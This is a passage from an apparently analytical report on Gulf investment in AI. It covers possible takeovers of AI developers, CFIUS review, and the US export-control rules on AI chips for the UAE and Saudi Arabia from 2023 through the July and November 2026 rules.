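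Gulf investors would have more influence in a slump. If AI companies couldn't raise money on the stock market but still had to pay their computing bills, a fund with cash could demand much more than a discount. Anthropic's commitments total roughly $900 billion over a longer period, so even its current cash wouldn't protect it indefinitely. OpenAI looks more exposed because it is still private and trying to finish its funding round.

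### Buying a whole developer

*Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs, 2026) reports that Anthropic was valued at $1.5 trillion in its stock market debut. The PIF and Mubadala together own less than $1.3 trillion of assets, much of it hard to sell. Abu Dhabi's other funds could cover the difference on paper, but a buyer of the whole company would also have to pay more than the market price and then keep paying for computing.

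No buyer, however rich, could take over Anthropic against its founders' wishes. Amazon's and Google's non-voting shares would generally become Class A shares when sold, but all Class A shares combined would still carry only 49.9 percent of the general vote. A buyer who owned them all would be entitled to all future profit but could not elect any directors if the founders voted together. The buyer would have to persuade the founders and probably the trust, although Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

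A friendly deal would then go to CFIUS. The committee has 45 days for a first review and 45 more for an investigation, which it normally conducts when the buyer is a foreign state. The president then has 15 days to decide whether to block the deal. Since MGX has done business with a Trump family company, any approval by the current administration would bring accusations of favoritism.

Past Gulf investments in the US have had mixed results. CFIUS allowed Dubai's state-owned DP World to buy operations at six American ports in 2006, but DP World sold them because of a strong outcry in Congress. In 2023 Bloomberg reported that the US government had forced a Saudi Aramco venture fund to sell its shares in Rain, a small American AI chip company. Abu Dhabi, however, has been the main owner of the American chipmaker GlobalFoundries since 2009, even though the company makes chips for the US military.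 But even with a rich owner, GlobalFoundries stopped trying to make the most advanced chips in 2018 because the cost was too high.

Washington seems most likely to refuse outright to let a Gulf state buy a frontier laboratory, because the laboratory's models matter far more to national security than port cranes do. If it did agree, it would probably insist on conditions. When it let Nippon Steel buy US Steel in June 2025, it took a "golden share" that lets the president veto certain decisions. For an AI developer, it could require American directors, keep the weights in the United States and bar the owner from technical information. Under those conditions, the Gulf state would own the whole company without controlling what the company's machines ran.

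The staff could also leave. A buyer gets the weights, contracts and leases, but it cannot force researchers to stay, and rival laboratories would try to recruit them as soon as the deal was announced.

A smaller developer would be much cheaper to buy, and buying one outside the United States would largely avoid CFIUS review, though other governments review foreign takeovers too. MGX is already planning up to 3 gigawatts of computing in France with one such developer, the French company Mistral, and the state investment bank Bpifrance. Mistral is to have priority access to the machines. Buying a developer like Mistral would give MGX a working laboratory with experienced staff, but MGX would still have to get that laboratory to the frontier.

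## US chip licensing for the Gulf from 2023 to 2025

From November 2023 until the end of 2025, exporting advanced AI chips in quantity to the UAE or Saudi Arabia required a US license. American companies received licenses before G42 and Humain, which waited until November 2025 for permission to buy tens of thousands of chips of their own. By then, the US government had asked for much more than security commitments.

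### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs its AI chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, and other firms build them into servers, often in Asia. A server can travel from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi without passing through the United States. US export law still applies because of the foreign direct product rule, which covers a foreign-made chip if the manufacturer used certain American technology, software or equipment and the chip is going to a destination or buyer specified by BIS. Every factory able to make leading AI chips uses such equipment, so in practice the rule covers every leading AI chip sent to those destinations or buyers.

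Whether a particular sale needs a license then depends on the chip, the country and the buyer. BIS rates chips by their total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers used

Nvidia's H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. A GB300's is about 40,000. The strictest controls start at 4,800, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, has a TPP of just under 5,000, so it is covered. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 is also covered if its performance is high enough for its area, which makes it harder for chipmakers to avoid the controls by splitting one large chip into several.

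BIS sorts countries into lettered groups, and a country can be in several at once. Group A contains close partners, and group B countries qualify for some exceptions to licensing. Group D lists countries of concern to the US, in numbered columns by type of concern: D:1 for national security, D:3 for chemical and biological weapons, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. Before July 2026, the UAE was in B, D:3 and D:4, according to the Federal Register. Being in group D disqualified it from some of the exceptions available to group B countries. For example, a company could not use the exception for temporary exports to show a drone subject to missile technology controls at an Emirati arms fair.

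The last factor is the buyer. Since November 2023, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China has needed a license for these chips even if its data center is in Dubai.

### The 2023 extension to the Gulf

The first controls on AI chips, in October 2022, were aimed at China. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the license requirement to countries in country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in its favored groups A:5 or A:6. The change, made in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), took effect on November 17, 2023. Nvidia had disclosed in August 2023 that the government already required licenses for some customers in the Middle East.

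The chip license requirement applied to the UAE and Saudi Arabia because they were in Country Group D:4, so a classification meant for missile parts came to govern data centers. Israel was also in D:4 but was exempt because it was in A:6 too.

The terms were generous on paper. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set no limit on quantity and said it would presume approval for buyers outside the embargoed countries, unless their parent companies were from China or similar countries. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024), a set of corrections from BIS, clarified that chips not designed or marketed for data centers could still go to the Gulf without a license. This helped people buying graphics cards for games, but developers don't use those cards to build frontier training clusters.

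Licenses were hard to get despite the presumption of approval. Microsoft says it was one of the few companies that obtained licenses to ship GPUs to the UAE under the Biden administration, and it credits this to its work on the licenses' security conditions. Even with a presumption of approval, officials can take as long as they like to decide, or approve a sale on terms that few buyers can meet.

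### Microsoft's agreement with G42

Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42, in April 2024, came with a contract called the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite the name, the parties are two companies. They drafted it in consultation with both governments, and Microsoft also took suggestions from members of both parties in Congress. It binds them to meet or exceed US standards on

- cybersecurity and the physical security of sites
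- export controls and technology transfer
- data protection and responsible use of AI
- checks on who their customers are.

Microsoft adds that it has built a compliance system that includes auditing, but it doesn't mention Chinese equipment in its account. Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. In April 2024, The New York Times reported that G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations as part of the arrangement. It is therefore unclear whether removing the equipment was a written duty that Microsoft could enforce or a promise made to US officials.

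In making this choice, G42 gave up Huawei, which could sell to it without US permission, and became dependent on suppliers that needed that permission.

Licenses approved in 2024 let Microsoft build up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE, using a mix of A100s, H100s and H200s. An H100 is a little over three times as fast as an A100, so this was about 6,800 H100-equivalents, or 3 percent of the computing power at the world's largest single site in February 2025. Microsoft owned and controlled the chips, and used them to offer its own models and those of OpenAI, Anthropic and others to customers in the country. G42 was a partner that sold services running on them.

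### The AI Diffusion Rule and its limits

In January 2025, during its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a license to send advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions based on how far Washington trusted the buyer. The law firm Perkins Coie describes three tiers. Companies from the United States and 18 allies could generally buy without a license. Embargoed countries and Macau remained almost completely shut out. All other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, were in the middle tier and faced several limits.

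| Route for chips into a Gulf state | Limit | Roughly equal to |
|---|---|---|
| Small direct orders, no license | 26.9 million TPP per buyer each year | 670 GB300s |
| Ordinary licenses | 790 million TPP for the whole country through 2027 | 20,000 GB300s |
| The same, after the government gave security assurances | Up to 1.58 billion TPP | 40,000 GB300s |
| A local company with "validated" status | 633 million TPP in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 16,000 GB300s, rising to 127,000 |
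| An American company with "validated" status | 7 percent of its own AI computing in any one such country | Depends on the company |

The GB300 figures use a total processing performance (TPP) of 40,000 per chip. To get validated status, a company had to undergo a review by several government departments and make detailed security commitments. It was still by far the best route for a company like G42, because the allowance did not count against the national limit and several companies in one country could each have their own.

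BIS's stated policy in January 2025 was to allow many chips, but not enough to develop the most advanced models. It set the allowances for validated local companies about 12 months, or one generation, behind the clusters it thought developers would need for those models. It said that buyers under the national limit would be able to develop any models "short of the frontier". This is as direct an answer as Washington has given to the third premise of the optimistic case, that it will keep allowing the Gulf states to buy the compute they need.

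The limits were looser than critics sometimes suggested. The GB300s in the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE should have a total TPP of 3.4 to 4.0 billion. If G42 had been validated, it could have owned chips with a total TPP of 4.27 billion by the last quarter of 2026, so the first phase would have fitted within the limit. The full gigawatt would have exceeded it, since filling the site with GB300s would bring the total to 17 to 20 billion, more than three times what one validated Emirati company could have owned in 2027.

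An American owner would have had trouble too. If no more than 7 percent of a company's computing could be in the UAE, then a gigawatt there required

1 gigawatt ÷ 0.07 = about 14 gigawatts in total

assuming similar chips everywhere. That is nearly as much as all the data centers that Epoch AI tracks put together. Several American companies could have shared the campus, but no single one could have built the gigawatt.

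The rule also put the first export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models. A laboratory that trained such a model in Abu Dhabi might have needed a license for the weights as well as the hardware. Open-weight models were exempt, and Gulf customers could still use any American model over the internet.

None of these limits ever restricted a Gulf buyer. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply, and on May 13 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, issued a decision on the announcement a year later. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the rule, though often described as repealed, was still legally in effect and that Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to rescind it. It also concluded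 that the announcement counted as a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury advises exporters to keep checking their sales against the unenforced rule, since the government has five years to bring a case. Prosecution for relying on the government's own announcement seems unlikely, but lawyers would probably still raise the risk on a billion-dollar order.

The end of enforcement meant less for buyers in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh than for buyers in India, for example. According to the law firm Covington, BIS went back to enforcing the requirement as it had stood before January 2025. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were still in D:4, so every large purchase still needed a license. Without the schedule of limits, G42 no longer had a ceiling, but it also had no published number that it could expect to receive if it met the conditions.

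### The May 2025 framework

Two days after that announcement, the US and UAE presidents unveiled the 5-gigawatt campus. It was based on an agreement between the two governments, the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. The US Department of Commerce published a summary that didn't give a number of chips. The best-known terms come from press reports, so they should be kept separate from the official summary.

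The published terms reserve the campus's computing for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers, and the UAE promises strict measures against diversion. The two governments would work together to verify customers' identities. G42 would lead a consortium investing in AI infrastructure abroad, including in the United States. The White House said at the time that the UAE had committed to invest in, build or finance American data centers at least as large and as powerful as those in the Emirates.

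Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, but the figure was not officially published. If one-fifth were set aside for G42, as in the draft described earlier, G42 would get 100,000 a year and American companies 400,000. These figures are consistent with the plan for a 5-gigawatt campus. At 2.0 to 2.3 kilowatts each, 500,000 GB300s need 1.0 to 1.2 gigawatts, so five years of deliveries would use roughly the full 5 gigawatts. G42's share would use about 200 megawatts of new capacity a year.

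Compared with the rule it replaced, the reported deal was most generous to American companies. G42's first-year delivery of 100,000 GB300s would have a total processing performance (TPP) of 4 billion, a little less than the old rule would have let it own as a validated company by the end of 2026. G42 would have clearly exceeded that limit only with the second year's delivery. Most of the deal consisted of the other 400,000 chips a year, which would have gone to American companies, with G42 at most leasing them the facilities.

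The promise to match every Emirati data center with an American one could be expensive. Matching all 5 gigawatts would bring the total to about $380 billion, double the campus's estimated cost and nearly as much as Mubadala's entire portfolio. The burden could be smaller, because "finance" can include loans and partners can presumably put in some of the money. MGX's stake in Stargate's American sites may also count toward the promise, and the investments could earn a good return. But the promise still directs a large part of Abu Dhabi's AI spending to data centers that the UAE neither hosts nor controls.

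The Associated Press's *Microsoft to ship 60,000 Nvidia AI chips to UAE under US-approved deal* links the UAE's access to chips to a wider pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects. The UAE made that pledge in March 2025 for a ten-year period, which averages $140 billion a year, more than three times the estimated cost of the Stargate UAE gigawatt. Pledges of this size usually include a lot of money that would have been invested anyway, and it is hard to say how much of this investment resulted from access to chips.

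The framework's public terms address China only indirectly. The UAE promised to prevent diversion and to bring its security rules closer to American ones. On May 13, BIS warned companies about the legal risks of using Huawei's Ascend AI chips. It also announced that supplying advanced chips to train models for Chinese companies could require a license if the seller had reason to know of a military-intelligence or weapons use. A Gulf data center that bought Huawei chips, or rented American ones to a Chinese customer with such a use, could therefore face legal trouble even without a clause about China in the framework. By then it had also become quite difficult for G42 to return to its old Chinese suppliers.

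### The wait for licenses, and what Microsoft could ship

Under the framework, each exporter still had to apply for a license, and there was no visible progress for months. Firstpost reported that Commerce's restrictions on Nvidia chips had delayed progress on the campus. Press reports in October 2025 said the first approvals for American companies came only after the Emirates had drawn up concrete plans for matching investment in the United States. If that is right, waiting for those plans delayed the chips in those months at least as much as security concerns did.

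In September 2025, four months after the framework, Microsoft became the first company to receive a license for the UAE under the Trump administration. The license covered GB300s with the computing power of 60,400 A100s. Microsoft announced it on November 3.

Many reports turned this into a much bigger number. The Associated Press (2025) wrote that Microsoft could ship more than 60,000 Nvidia chips, including GB300s. But Microsoft was counting in A100s, and a GB300 is about eight times as fast on the 16-bit numbers common in training:

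60,400 ÷ 8 = about 7,500 GB300s

Longport's *The first lifting of restrictions on NVIDIA AI chip exports*, a summary for investors, supports the smaller figure. It reports that the license would nearly double the number of advanced chips Microsoft had in the UAE and quadruple its total computing power there. An increase from 21,500 to 81,900 A100-equivalents is close to fourfold. But Microsoft had at most 21,500 chips in the country before, so adding 60,000 would have far more than doubled the count.

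At the speeds assumed for Stargate UAE, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about six months on 7,500 GB300s, compared with less than a month on 60,000. The 7,500 chips would draw 15 to 17 megawatts. Microsoft planned to use them as it had used the earlier chips, to run finished models for customers.

American companies also pay for some of the Gulf's AI infrastructure. Microsoft expects to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE from 2023 to 2029, including its stake in G42 and more than $10 billion of capital spending on data centers. Under both the Biden and Trump administrations, the first advanced AI chips licensed for the UAE belonged to an American company.

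G42 was still waiting for direct access to the best chips. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and a G42 director, said that G42 had made "enormous progress" on the systems it needed to comply with US law and that direct access would be "part of G42's future", according to ARY News' *Microsoft to invest over $15 billion in UAE*. A top Microsoft executive predicted that other large American companies would be licensed next, and possibly G42, according to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025). Microsoft had an interest in saying so, but the prediction proved correct within weeks.

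### The November 2025 authorizations

On November 19, 2025, the US Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain to each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 GB300s. Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) called the approvals a major boost to both countries' ambitions. The Middle East Institute (2026), a Washington research group, treats them as a regulatory precedent and a core part of what it calls the Trump administration's "Compute Diplomacy". The precedent was that a Gulf company could own a large cluster outright, since earlier large approvals had gone to American companies operating in the region.

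Humain reached this point faster than G42, which had spent nearly two years removing Chinese equipment and building a compliance system. Humain was six months old and had no equivalent of G42's Microsoft agreement, but it received the same number of chips. Washington probably wanted to treat the two governments equally in the week the Saudi crown prince visited. A less likely explanation is that G42's efforts counted for less than they seemed to.

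The US Department of Commerce required both companies to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not list them. It said that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements" and would monitor compliance, which suggests officials were still settling some of the details when they announced the approvals. The following February, it came out in Congress that G42 had agreed to let American officials check how its clusters are used, which may show what the requirements involved. Nothing comparable is public for Humain.

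The approved number, 35,000 GB300s, was far below what either company wanted. It was about a third of G42's reported annual share and less than 6 percent of the 600,000 chips that Humain said it planned to buy. Those 35,000 chips have a combined TPP of 1.4 billion, close to the 1.58 billion that Biden's Diffusion Rule would have let a validated G42 own in the last quarter of 2025. The Trump administration had called that rule "ill-conceived," and its own approval did not come with the same published timetable for more chips.

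This was a useful cluster but not a leading one. It was equivalent to about 88,000 H100s, less than a third of what the world's largest single site had in June 2025.

### What Washington asked for, and when the chips came

Both the Biden and Trump administrations attached security conditions at every step. The requirement to break with Chinese suppliers began with the Microsoft deal and has remained in place. The Trump administration also required investment in the United States and reserved most of the computing in Abu Dhabi for American companies. Biden's officials were willing to specify the number of chips in advance, but kept it below what frontier AI required. The Trump administration was willing to discuss far larger numbers, but G42 and Humain had to wait for each approval without knowing how many chips it would cover.

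| Promise | License | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's agreement with G42, April 2024 | To Microsoft, in 2024 | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE by November 2025 |
| US-UAE framework, May 2025: American companies | To Microsoft, after four months | About 7,500 GB300s; Smith expected them in "months, not years" |
| US-UAE framework, May 2025: G42 | To G42, after six months | Up to 35,000 GB300s; still unclear a year later how many were installed |
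| Nvidia's deal with Humain, May 2025 | To Humain, after six months | Up to 35,000 GB300s; deliveries still unclear a year later |

A wait of four to six months is short for a sale this sensitive, and it probably did little harm to Stargate UAE, because Khazna needed about another year after G42 had its license to finish the first two buildings. The uncertainty may have been more damaging than the delay, because a company that doesn't know whether it will receive 35,000 chips or 100,000 can't easily plan a training program, recruit researchers or promise them chips.

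G42's wait was also longer than it appears in the table. Nineteen months passed between Microsoft's investment and G42's own authorization, and in that time the companies that gained chips in the Emirates were American. This order suits a country that wants to host chips, because it can start earning rent early, but one that wants to develop its own AI loses more than a year of practice.

The November 2025 approvals also covered a fixed quantity of chips. G42 would have needed 12 to 14 authorizations of the same size to fill Stargate UAE's one gigawatt of capacity with GB300s, and the US government could have made new demands each time. In July 2026, BIS stopped requiring these authorizations for approved buyers in the UAE, but Humain still has to apply for them.

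## The US rules in force since July 2026

On July 10, 2026, BIS moved the UAE to a group of favored countries but kept the license requirement for AI chips sent there, except to recipients on a short list. The UAE's government agencies and eight American companies are on the list with no end date. G42 and Core42 will lose their places on April 6, 2027 unless BIS acts first.

### What the new country group changes

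BIS took the UAE out of groups D:3 and D:4, two of its lists of countries of concern, and put it in A:5, which includes India, South Korea and European states, according to TNW. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reported that the change would make it easier to export commercial satellites and spacecraft as well as chips. Much of the easing comes through a license exception called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which lets approved recipients get many military and dual-use goods without individual licenses.

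BIS justified the promotion mainly by pointing to the UAE's help against Iran, including during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign of 2026. It also cited more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, object that it is unclear what the United States got in return.

Leaving D:4 would normally have ended the UAE's license requirement for AI chips, because BIS was enforcing it only for countries in D:1, D:4 and D:5 and for companies with Chinese parents. BIS therefore added the UAE to the requirement by name. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* explains that the UAE is now in the favored group but has the same chip license requirement as before. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* likewise warns exporters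 that the new country group does not by itself lift the restrictions on AI chip sales.

A shipment is exempt from the license requirement only if "the ultimate consignee and all end users" are on the approved list. The ultimate consignee is the main party abroad that receives the goods. A buyer who only pays for the chips apparently does not have to be on the list, so MGX could finance a cluster that OpenAI received and used without anyone needing a license.

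BIS estimates that the rule will spare exporters about 50 license applications a year, saving 25 hours of paperwork worth $950. The wait for a license, which The Jerusalem Post notes can take months, matters far more than the paperwork, and a buyer can't be sure of getting one.

BIS put the rule into effect the day it released it, without a public comment period, because US export control law exempts such rules from the usual procedure. BIS could use the same exemption to narrow the rule just as quickly.

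### Who is on the list

The table follows the text in the Federal Register.

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a license | STA | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | April 6, 2027 |
| MGX | No, but BIS intends to review license applications favorably | No | None |
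| State-owned corporations, and contractors or grantees of government agencies | No, unless listed separately | No | None |
| Any other company | No, unless BIS adds it | No | None |

BIS set no limit on the number of chips an approved entity can receive. This is a large change from November 2025, when G42's license covered 35,000 GB300s.

G42 and Core42 lack the STA rights that the American companies have. BIS wants the American companies to be able to bring in security equipment for their data centers, such as thermal imaging cameras, without a license, but G42 and Core42 are exempt only for computing hardware. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* notes this limit and adds that MGX is not an approved entity. MGX has an official promise that its license applications will be treated sympathetically, which could matter a lot in practice, but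 it must still apply for each license.

Anthropic is the most notable American company missing. Its chief executive opposed large training clusters in the Gulf, so the company may never have asked to be included. It could apply, or rent machines in the UAE from Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

### OpenAI and the ownership of its chips

OpenAI can ship GB300s to a data center of its own in Abu Dhabi without asking BIS about quantity or timing. The rules are harder to apply to Stargate UAE because several companies share the work. Oracle, which will help operate the cluster, is also an approved entity, but Epoch AI thinks G42 will probably own the chips, and G42's approval has an end date.

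After April 6, the exporter will need a license for a shipment whose ultimate consignee is G42, even though OpenAI will use the chips. It will not need one if Oracle or OpenAI receives the shipment. The companies' undisclosed contract therefore determines whether the deadline affects the cluster.

It also gives them a reason to let an American company own the later chips. That would keep the project on schedule, but the UAE would lose its best chance of taking over the machines when OpenAI's lease ends.

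Khazna, the G42 subsidiary that built the halls, has no entry of its own. BIS extended the American companies' approval to all their subsidiaries, but G42's entry lists only one, G42 Cloud Technology. Khazna can presumably still own the buildings, since a landlord neither receives nor uses the chips, but it would be unwise for Khazna to take delivery of any.

### G42 before and after April 6, 2027

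Until the deadline, G42 can receive as many AI chips as Nvidia and AMD will sell it. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE could be working by February or March 2027, so most of the chips for those buildings can arrive in time. The buildings for the other 800 megawatts are unlikely to be ready before 2028. They would need about 350,000 to 400,000 GB300s, or a smaller number of newer chips. At 35,000 chips a license, that many GB300s would require ten or more licenses. G42 could buy the chips before the deadline, but they are expensive and would become outdated in storage.

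BIS described the deadline differently in two places. In its explanation of the rule, it said that if G42 and Core42 "fail to become U.S. companies" by April 6, they will have to apply to keep their status. The list itself, which is the binding part, includes a note under which their authorization will expire automatically on that date "absent subsequent notice by BIS". The note does not mention ownership, so it seems that becoming U.S. companies would not be enough unless BIS also published a notice, and that BIS could extend the authorization without any change of ownership.

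BIS did not define a US company either. Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* takes the term to mean a company headquartered in the United States, which is how BIS describes the eight American companies on the list. But for Chinese companies, BIS also looks at where the ultimate parent is headquartered. Under that test, G42 could not qualify just by opening a head office in Texas, and Sheikh Tahnoun would probably have to give up control of the company.

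The rule would not take away chips G42 already had on April 6. G42 could go on running them, renting them out or training models on them. It would need licenses for new deliveries, and probably for transferring machines to another company in the UAE.

G42's simplest course may be to apply again. Officials have 30 days to decide on a request and BIS then has five days to tell the applicant, so G42 would have to apply by early March to get an answer before the deadline. February would be safer, because BIS set no time limit for the last step, adding an approved company to the list. G42 has a good case on compliance, since it has removed its Chinese equipment and agreed to let American officials monitor its clusters. But BIS still put an end date on G42's approval, which suggests that this record may not be enough.

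### The talks on an American owner

Within a week of the rule, The Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). In early September, Bloomberg reported that G42 had held exploratory talks on raising billions of dollars from outside investors. On September 4, it reported that G42 was considering selling a majority stake to American companies, partly to protect its access to chips. AGBI's *AI giants Humain and G42 look to raise outside capital* summarizes both Bloomberg reports.

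Bloomberg's sources also described the alternative of setting up a new company in the United States, and said G42 had made no final decision. G42 did not deny the report, but said that it was focused on its long-term growth strategy and did not comment on confidential discussions. No deal seems to have become public by early December, four months before the deadline.

Reports of the sale changed from "some shares" in July to a majority in September. G42 may have concluded that a minority sale would not satisfy BIS, since Microsoft and Silver Lake already own minority stakes. Or the newspapers' sources may just have known different things.

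Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, publicly defended the rule in July. He argued that the UAE's new status would strengthen AI security and disputed commentary he considered "inaccurate" (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

### Whether an American G42 would still be an Emirati developer

The answer depends mostly on which of three forms the change takes.

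If American companies bought a majority of G42, its staff might stay in Abu Dhabi, but the new owners could decide whether it trained frontier models, how many chips its researchers got and who could have the finished weights. Google has owned DeepMind since 2014, though many of DeepMind's researchers work in London. Britain gets skilled jobs and new start-ups, but its government can't decide what DeepMind trains. The UAE would be in much the same position with G42. It would host an American developer and own a minority of the shares, and the models would be Emirati only in the sense that they were made there.

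That sale would also be hard to undo, because once G42 was an American business, CFIUS could review any attempt by Emirati investors to buy back control.

In the second form, G42 would have a new American parent company, with the present owners still in charge. G42 would remain an Emirati developer in substance, because the same people would choose what it trained. But the arrangement would fail if BIS looked at who ultimately controlled the company. It would also put the parent company under the direct authority of American courts and regulators.

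G42 could instead split into an American-controlled company that owns the chips and rents them out, and a separate Emirati laboratory that keeps the researchers and the models. The laboratory would then be a real Emirati developer, and it would control the machines for as long as it rented them. Its weakness would be its low priority as a customer, because a chip owner with American shareholders has no particular reason to turn away OpenAI so that a smaller local laboratory can do trial runs. Abu Dhabi could reduce this risk by reserving capacity in the sale contract, and such a clause might help its hopes of developing a frontier model more than a higher sale price would.

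The third premise of the optimistic case, that Washington will keep letting the Gulf states buy compute, therefore looks fairly strong for chips going to the UAE. It looks much weaker for chips that Emirati companies can own, though UAE government agencies are an important exception.

### TII and the state's own laboratories

Emirati government agencies have better terms than G42. They can receive unlimited AI chips without a license, and their approval has no end date. A ministry with enough money could apparently buy 100,000 GB300s and set up its own AI laboratory.

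TII might be able to own a cluster on those terms, depending on its legal form. It can if it is a government agency, like the council it belongs to, but the exemption does not cover state-owned corporations or separate bodies funded by government grants. BIS also did not say whether "government agencies of the UAE" includes those of a single emirate such as Abu Dhabi, although Squire Patton Boggs reads the category broadly. A careful exporter would ask BIS before shipping anything to TII.

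TII's parent council could not order the chips and pass them on to TII. If TII's researchers used the machines, TII would be an end user, and all end users must be approved. The same problem would arise if an agency hired an unlisted contractor to run its cluster. The agency could hire Microsoft or Oracle, or Core42 until April, but the exemption works best for an agency with its own engineers, and few agencies have people who can keep a 100,000-GPU cluster running.

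TII and MBZUAI can avoid the question by renting chips over a network, as TII did when it trained Falcon on Amazon's machines. Customers who rent this way have generally not counted as recipients of the hardware. If they had, the November 2026 rule on Chinese customers would hardly have been necessary.

The agencies' exemption is the only route in the rule by which the Emirati state can own a large cluster without an American shareholder or an expiry date. It may be meant for ordinary government computing and defense. The US government would probably notice if a ministry began ordering tens of thousands of chips, and it could amend the list within days.

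### A new private laboratory

A new private AI company in Abu Dhabi that wanted 5,000 GB300s would need a license because it is not on the list. BIS set no minimum quantity for this requirement, so it applies even to a single server. The 5,000 GB300s would draw 10 to 12 megawatts and cost around $400 million in a finished data center, at Epoch AI's rate for Stargate UAE. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on them would take about nine months.

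Its other choice is to ask BIS for an advisory opinion that would add it to the list:

1. The company sends BIS a request, which can cover AI chips, STA or both.
2. Within 30 days, the secretary of commerce decides, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser.
3. Within five days of the decision, BIS tells the company and, if the answer is yes, starts the process of adding it to the list.

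This procedure is quick by export control standards. It is also quite political, since it names three senior officials and leaves out the Defense and Energy departments, which normally help review license applications. BIS did not say that a request succeeds automatically if officials miss the 30-day deadline.

The criteria favor established companies. BIS judges each request by US national security and foreign policy interests, "including the applicant's compliance capabilities and track record". A new laboratory has no track record and may not yet have a compliance officer. An investor with close ties to China would make approval much less likely. Well-known founders, American shareholders or support from Sheikh Tahnoun might make up for a short history, though none of these is in the published criteria.

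Most such companies would do better to rent at first. They could start within weeks on machines owned by Core42 or an American cloud company, then apply for their own chips after a year or two of clean records. The license requirement is therefore a fairly small obstacle for a new laboratory. It becomes a serious one once the laboratory is large enough that owning a cluster is cheaper than renting, which is about when it starts trying to reach the frontier.

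### Computing power for Chinese companies

Until November 2026, a Gulf cloud company could usually rent American chips to a Chinese customer over the internet, as long as it had no reason to suspect a military-intelligence or weapons use. A rule that took effect on November 19 restricts such rentals worldwide. BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, so BIS, which will decide G42's application, evidently does not make chip policy alone.

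The new requirement applies when an exporter knows that chips will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) gives the threshold as a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. A chip's TPP is its highest result at any number length. A GB300 performs about 15,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, which makes its TPP about 60,000, compared with 40,000 on 8-bit numbers. The threshold is therefore

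12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200 GB300s

This threshold is very low. Two hundred GB300s fill just under three of Nvidia's large racks and make up roughly 0.2 percent of what the first phase of Stargate UAE can hold. A 10²⁶ FLOP training run on them would take about 18 years. In effect, BIS lets Gulf providers serve small Chinese customers, such as a trading company that wants a chatbot, but not Chinese AI labs.

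Companies on the July list are not exempt from the new requirement. BIS stated in July that approval does not override the controls on particular uses and users in part 744 of the export regulations, and it put the new requirement in that part. If Core42 rented 400 GB300s to a Chinese company, further chips for that data center would need a license even though Core42 is approved. The same would apply to OpenAI.

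The requirement also covers chips that are already installed. If a provider imports them for local customers and later offers them to a Chinese company above the threshold, the change of use can require a license. Providers cannot avoid this by dividing the work among several buildings, because BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and balance their work as one system. If the UAE spreads its campus across well-connected sites around the country, they might count as one data center. Operators would then have to keep Chinese customers on separate machines or turn the larger ones away.

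A provider that was already supplying a Chinese company above the threshold has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. Otherwise it may "face future export restrictions". That date is seven weeks before G42's own deadline, when any past dealings with Chinese customers would be especially awkward. Morrison Foerster adds that BIS made contestable claims about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal, which could worry a provider that has already ended them.

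The rules exempt commercial recommenders, apparently systems that choose which videos or products to show a user. A Chinese shopping or video app might therefore remain a large customer in the Gulf.

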